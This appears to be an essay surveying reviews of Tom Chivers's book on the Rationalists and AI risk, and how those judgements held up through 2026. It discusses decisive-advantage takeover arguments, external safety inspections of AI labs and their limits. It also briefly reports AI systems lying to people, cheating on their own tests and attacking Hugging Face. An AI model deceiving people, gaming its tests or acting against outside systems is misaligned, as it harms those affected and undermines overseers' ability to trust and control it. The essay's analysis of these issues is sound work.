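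The criticism is fair, and Chivers's own session supports it, since mistaking fear for an objection is the kind of error his chapters on bias warn about. One session can't show that CFAR's methods work in general. Ziqin Ng did find a remedy in the book, which was to use knowledge of biases to check one's own arguments instead of other people's.

McCluskey's second correction directly affects the case for AI risk. He thinks Chivers gives only "vague hints" about why other AIs could not stop one bad AI. The chess example explains why a machine would resist its owner, but if many machines of similar ability exist, the others might restrain it. Leading Rationalists reply that the first AI to cross some threshold, such as human-level intelligence, would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals.

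The value of a head start depends on how fast the machines improve. Suppose one project is 30 days ahead of another. If both machines double in ability every year, the leader is only about 6% more capable. If they double every two days, the leader is 15 doublings ahead, or more than 30,000 times as capable, and the second machine offers no protection. McCluskey notes that the claim is controversial but might be right even without such rapid growth. Chivers needed to argue for it in either case, because if it is false, a badly designed machine could be dangerous without ending humanity.

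McCluskey also objects to Chivers's description of Yudkowsky and the Rationalists as "thoroughgoing utilitarians". He says most leading Rationalists are consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Utilitarians are consequentialists who count only everyone's total wellbeing. Other consequentialists may also value knowledge or freedom for its own sake, or be unsure what to value. McCluskey says that Rationalists do make utilitarian-style calculations, but worry about whether they are maximising the right quantity. The label obscures this worry, which is important because it is close to their worry about AI.

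It was common to call the Rationalists utilitarians, and Aaronson also writes of their "utilitarianism". The label exposed them to criticism. Matt, a Goodreads reader, wrote in July 2019 that "they're all utilitarians" and that utilitarianism appeals mainly to people more comfortable with numbers than with human beings. McCluskey's distinction is a reply to at least the first claim.

McCluskey makes a smaller correction about Odysseus, whom Chivers uses to explain why an agent would protect its goals. In the myth, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast before he hears the Sirens. Chivers says their song would change what Odysseus wants. McCluskey points out that it might only deceive him about what would happen if he steered towards them. The difference matters for a machine because it would have a reason to correct a false belief but not to reverse a change in its goals.

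The last main correction is about policy. Chivers reports that Holden Karnofsky, who directed large grants to AI safety, wanted governments and companies to sign treaties requiring outsiders to examine the design of any human-level AI before its makers switched it on. Chivers recognized that firms might lie. McCluskey thinks that is "hardly the only problem", because the plan assumes a few large attempts, like the first atomic bomb or the first moon landing. He expects software developers to make hundreds of promising attempts and to switch on new versions perhaps millions of times. If a developer changed one number every day and each review took a month, a year's versions would need thirty years of reviewing, and the developer would have a strong reason to cheat.

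He concluded that a workable treaty would have to single out a few design choices for scrutiny, and he saw few signs that experts agreed on which ones. His argument is with Karnofsky, whose view Chivers was only reporting. Still, it makes Mak's complaint about the lack of remedies seem a little harsh on Chivers, since the people Chivers interviewed had few remedies that other Rationalists believed in.

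McCluskey also disputes part of an explanation for LessWrong's decline that Chivers took from the economist Robin Hanson, who writes Overcoming Bias. Hanson said the community's founders were "full of themselves" and thought they had to do everything differently. McCluskey finds this partly right about two failed Rationalist ventures, MetaMed and Arbital, but says LessWrong mostly copied existing sites such as Reddit. Elton thinks Hanson's criticism is the strongest in the book, and finds it interesting that it came from one of the movement's central figures.

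Chris Leong wrote a short review, whose date is unknown. He wanted something to recommend to people who had read a popular blog post about AI risk and were ready for more. He found Yudkowsky's posts "ridiculously long" and thought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was hard to read without some philosophy and computer science, so Chivers's book filled a gap. Leong praised its introduction to alignment and forgave its omissions. Like McCluskey, he noticed that Chivers had mostly reduced CFAR to a single technique.

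### Whether Chivers was too close

McCluskey ended by wishing that Chivers and Yudkowsky would write a book together, and called this one "a close substitute for such a collaboration". He meant it as a compliment, but it resembles the criticism Aaronson had predicted. Readers did make that criticism, mostly on book sites, but Mak and Poole did not.

Tom H. wrote the harshest review, giving the book two stars on Goodreads in October 2019 and calling it "half science reporting, half fan letter". He admitted that he disliked the Rationalists, but he also suspected that Chivers had found the objections to their arguments in the same sources as the arguments, already answered. He thought the "sex cult" question was a red herring, and would rather have read about why the community's reasoning so often led to what its members already preferred. Tessa, who also gave two stars, wanted to know how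 much Yudkowsky and Bostrom had shaped AI safety compared with people working on computer security or fairness.

Tom H.'s complaint weakens Aaronson's defence. Aaronson was impressed that the Rationalists enjoyed Chivers's challenges, but people tend to enjoy objections they have answered many times. Gavin liked the book but regretted that the opponents Chivers interviewed made "patently poor arguments", such as that the community was a money-making cult, when better critics existed. Chivers would have found it harder to dismiss Gavin's example, the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist, who argued that alignment would require solving ethics and decision theory at once, problems that philosophers and economists have worked on for a very long time.

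Friendlier readers also noticed the tilt. On StoryGraph, topperfalkon gave the book four stars but said that Chivers touches on the more controversial criticisms and "largely dismisses them". The Goodreads reader who asked about MIRI had enjoyed seeing bad critics refuted, then wondered whether the pleasure came only from Chivers being nice to people who deserved it. These complaints were in the minority. Of 429 ratings on Goodreads, 294 were four or five stars and 35 were one or two, though people who choose such a book are probably well disposed to its subject.

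Chivers was openly sympathetic to the Rationalists. He replied to Aaronson's review within hours, saying that he was "honoured" and that Aaronson had clearly understood what he was trying to do. The EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, apparently has no separate review of the book, but Chivers answered questions there in March 2021. The LessWrong post announcing the session described the book as "generally well-received by community members".

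In the session, Chivers called himself "rationalist-adjacent". He described the community as a set of circles, with Yudkowsky, Alexander and a few others in the innermost, people who had once enjoyed one of Alexander's essays in the outermost, and himself somewhere in between. He said he loved the community but was "not really part of it". Asked whether an event for newcomers should recommend donating to MIRI, he said he "really likes" MIRI but advised against recommending it unless the organisers were very sure. He thought it was strange enough for newcomers to hear at a first meeting that they should give to malaria charities instead of cancer research.

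## How the 2019 judgements held up, 2020 to 2026

### The new title and Chivers's later views

The paperback of January 2021 was retitled *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*, after the community instead of the AI. Janklow & Nesbit gives the new subtitle as *Superintelligent AI and the Geeks Who Are Trying to Save Humanity's Future*, which brought back the "geeks" of Chivers's working title. Neither Chivers nor the publisher seems to have explained the change. The advertising also became kinder. The agents had once advertised a "sinister" subculture, whereas Hachette described people "trying to think rationally about intelligence" and promised reasons why they might be right or wrong.

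The book attracted little new criticism after 2019. In January 2020 the American journalist Jesse Singal gave away three copies to readers of his newsletter. He wrote in *Win A Copy Of A Fascinating Book About Human Rationality, Artificial Intelligence* that he liked the material on the community that Mak had found bizarre. He thought a book on AI alone would have been more boring, because a reporter can interview only so many experts before concluding that we will "know in a few decades". He also said the book was hard to buy in the United States, which may partly explain why most of its press reviews were British. No press review of the retitled edition has been found, and no later critic seems to have discussed the book at length.

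Chivers told an interviewer in 2020 that he didn't know how well he had portrayed the Rationalists. He also said that if he disagreed with Paul Crowley or with Anna Salamon of CFAR, his first reaction was to think he was probably wrong. This deference to two people he had interviewed gives some support to the readers who thought he was too close to the Rationalists.

Chivers still called the danger plausible, without giving a figure, but he donated to malaria and deworming charities instead of AI safety. One of his reasons was a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring it back tomorrow with ten times the money. You refuse, so he promises a trillion times as much. If you multiply the prize by its probability, some promise will be large enough to make handing over the wallet look sensible, however unlikely he is to return. Chivers wondered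 whether the case for AI safety research worked the same way.

The comparison with Pascal's mugging fails on Chivers's own figures. The mugger's argument depends on a probability so tiny that only an absurd prize can make up for it, but even Chivers's discounted estimate of the risk was 1% or 2%. A 1% chance of one's children dying is alarming without any astronomical numbers. His other reason was better, which was that he thought his money would make a difference to malaria but not to large research institutes.

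### Poole and the state of the art

Poole's 2019 description of the best AI as able to do little more than win at chess and read some medical scans was well out of date by 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates them by "time horizon", the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original results, or grew eightfold in a year. METR added much longer tasks for its November 2026 update, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. By definition,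 though, a model still fails half the tasks as long as its time horizon.

Progress was slower where nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models by rewarding success, which is easy with a computer program but hard with a choice of research direction.

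This unevenness is relevant to the researcher's view, which Poole answered with "Hmmm", that a world-destroying intelligence is a contradiction. The models are much better at achieving a given goal than at judging which goals are worth pursuing, which is closer to Yudkowsky's narrow sense of "intelligence" than to the researcher's. This supports Yudkowsky only weakly, because choosing a poor research question is very different from pursuing a disastrous goal.

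Poole's mistake doesn't undermine his conclusion, because he thought people should take the danger seriously even though he doubted the technology. The mistake doesn't prove the Rationalists right either, because faster progress in AI does not by itself show that a misaligned AI would destroy humanity. For example, someone in 2019 might have thought human-level machines had a 50% chance of arriving this century and, if they arrived, a 10% chance of killing everyone, for a total risk of 5%. If this person now concludes from METR's results that the machines are certain to arrive this century, the total rises to 10%. To go higher, the person needs a reason to think the machines are more likely to kill everyone if they arrive, for example that quick progress leaves too little time to work on alignment.

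A reviewer for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, listed the questions that remain open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. Nobody can settle these questions by measuring the length of the tasks a model can finish.

### Aaronson at OpenAI

In October 2019 Aaronson could not say whether AI would threaten civilisation even within 500 years. In June 2022 he announced in *OpenAI!* that he was taking a year's leave from his university to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI. He had known about Yudkowsky's warnings since about 2005 but had kept his distance from them, thinking that even if they were right, people knew too little about a future superintelligence to do anything useful about it.

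Aaronson gave two main reasons for changing his mind. GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's programs for producing text and pictures, had made worrying about human-level AI seem "more like prudence than like science fiction". His former student Paul Christiano had also laid the foundations of a mathematical theory of alignment. Aaronson was interested in whether a weaker agent can check the work of a stronger one. Checking is often easier than doing, as with a sudoku, and people might use that advantage to supervise a machine cleverer than they are. He warned that the advantage is usually much smaller in machine learning than it can be in theory.

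Matthew Green complained in 2019 that Aaronson's reasons for liking the Rationalists were largely social. The reasons Aaronson gave in 2022 were about AI. But he admitted that he had waited until the subject was respectable, and that his defence of waiting might be self-serving.

The leave grew to two years. In *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson said that after one "monster" revision, he didn't know whether his view of the importance of AI safety had changed in that time. In 2025 he read a draft of a new book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. In his post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson wished he had reached his current position earlier. He pointed out that AI systems had by then lied to people in pursuit of a goal and cheated on their own tests, as Yudkowsky had warned they would.

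Yet Aaronson was "not nearly as confident" of doom as they were. Chivers began with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI's goals are independent of its abilities. Aaronson doubted that this is true in the way that matters in practice, and he suspected that practical obstacles would slow any machine trying to take over the Earth in days. He still wanted governments to be much more cautious, and had come to share Chivers's conclusion that the danger is too likely to ignore.

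Aaronson also complicated Chivers's most flattering claim, that people might one day think Yudkowsky and his circle had saved the world. In a comment under the 2025 post, he said one could argue that Yudkowsky had helped to bring on what he feared, because his warnings played a direct role in founding DeepMind and OpenAI. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) supplies some evidence. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis met a co-founder at a conference that MIRI organised, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that Yudkowsky was critical in his decision to start the company. Chivers was right that the Rationalists had influence, but whether they made the world safer is much less clear than it looked in 2019.

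### McCluskey and outside scrutiny

McCluskey doubted that outsiders could examine every advanced AI before its makers switched it on, because he expected there to be far too many versions. The companies have since given some outsiders access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named four organisations that would study its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

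Transluce published the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They may read the models' raw reasoning and some of the company's unpublished alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish anything about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

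This arrangement avoids part of McCluskey's problem. Transluce will study the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception and similar faults. If the tests are good and OpenAI applies them to every version, outsiders don't need to examine each version themselves, though they may never know if the company skips one.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why it matters which version of a model is tested. By September 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the paper, the trouble arose long before the stage at which outsiders usually tested a model, so outside testers could not have caught it. Karnofsky's proposed treaty, as Chivers reported it, had a similar weakness, because an inspection just before launch comes too late if a model can do harm while its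 makers are still developing it.

Altman had promised outsiders "employee-like access" that September. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such work and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the scheme because it was voluntary, but said it fell short of Altman's promise.

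An assessment at the rival company Anthropic better shows what outsiders can achieve. METR spent part of the autumn studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a question closely related to the Rationalists' fear of machines that improve themselves. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it might help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust, although METR could tell them where the important gaps were.

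So companies will admit critics, and the critics can learn things the public would not otherwise hear. McCluskey's review might have led readers to expect less, but his doubt was about a treaty that would bind every developer, including dishonest ones. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered and kept control over what became public. Transluce's terms give it no power to stop a model, and its pilot has only just begun. These cases don't show whether compulsory inspection would work on a company with something to hide.

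### The argument without the journalist

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and they meant the title literally. They wanted a worldwide ban on the most advanced AI research, which governments would enforce by bombing data centres if necessary. Yudkowsky acknowledged to Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that some people might be turned off, but said that somebody "just has to say what's actually happening".

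The Guardian reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book on 22 September. This account uses only the extract reproduced in Currier (2025), *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed disasters that people ignored, such as leaded petrol. The Guardian's critic responded with predicted disasters that never came, such as Malthus's population collapse. Yudkowsky himself had once said that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The critic conceded that a person can be a "serial doom-monger, and still be right", which is similar to Poole's earlier point about cultists.

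The Spectator, which had published Poole, was much harsher this time. Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, called the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi, low-grade tech analysis" and terrible geopolitics. He accepted its account of how current models work and how little anyone understands them. His main objection was that it then jumps to an AI that could easily kill everyone, without showing why safeguards would have to fail. Ball also brought up Yudkowsky's followers, among them the activist known as Ziz, whose "extremist rationalist cult" is accused of leading to several murders and suicides. One violent offshoot doesn't make the whole community a cult, but it makes Chivers's chapter on the question seem less of a diversion than Mak thought.

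The most damaging review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier's *More Was Possible* in the magazine *Asterisk*, came from a Rationalist who shares their worry about superintelligence. Collier said that their argument had barely changed since 2008, although AI had changed completely. They argue that AIs will have alien goals because engineers now "grow" them through training instead of designing them. Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected engineers to design AIs by hand. Collier also complained that the book gives only two sentences to the idea that AI will leap suddenly from below human ability to far above it. If progress is gradual, people can learn from weaker systems and may get more than one chance. Yudkowsky replied that his case does not depend on a sudden leap, and Collier disagreed.

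McCluskey had found nearly the same gap in Chivers's book, which gave only "vague hints" about why other AIs could not stop a bad one. He still praised Chivers, while Collier told readers to skip the new book and read Yudkowsky's old posts. The difference is partly because Chivers claimed only that the danger was too likely to ignore. A missing step weakens that claim without necessarily defeating it, but one doubtful step is enough to refute the claim that everyone will certainly die. UnHerd's reviewer found the new book's argument compelling, though he thought its authors were probably overconfident and that a risk far below 25% would still be unacceptable.

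A handful of reviews is too few to tell whether critics were gentler with Chivers because he had doubts. Different people reviewed the two books, six years apart, and by 2025 AI was a political issue and a huge business. Chivers had also written a reporter's book about a community, with jokes and a personal story, while Yudkowsky and Soares had written a manifesto with parables. Mak had complained that Chivers offered too little on what to do about AI, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares offered a great deal, including a plan that Ball thought might well start a nuclear war.
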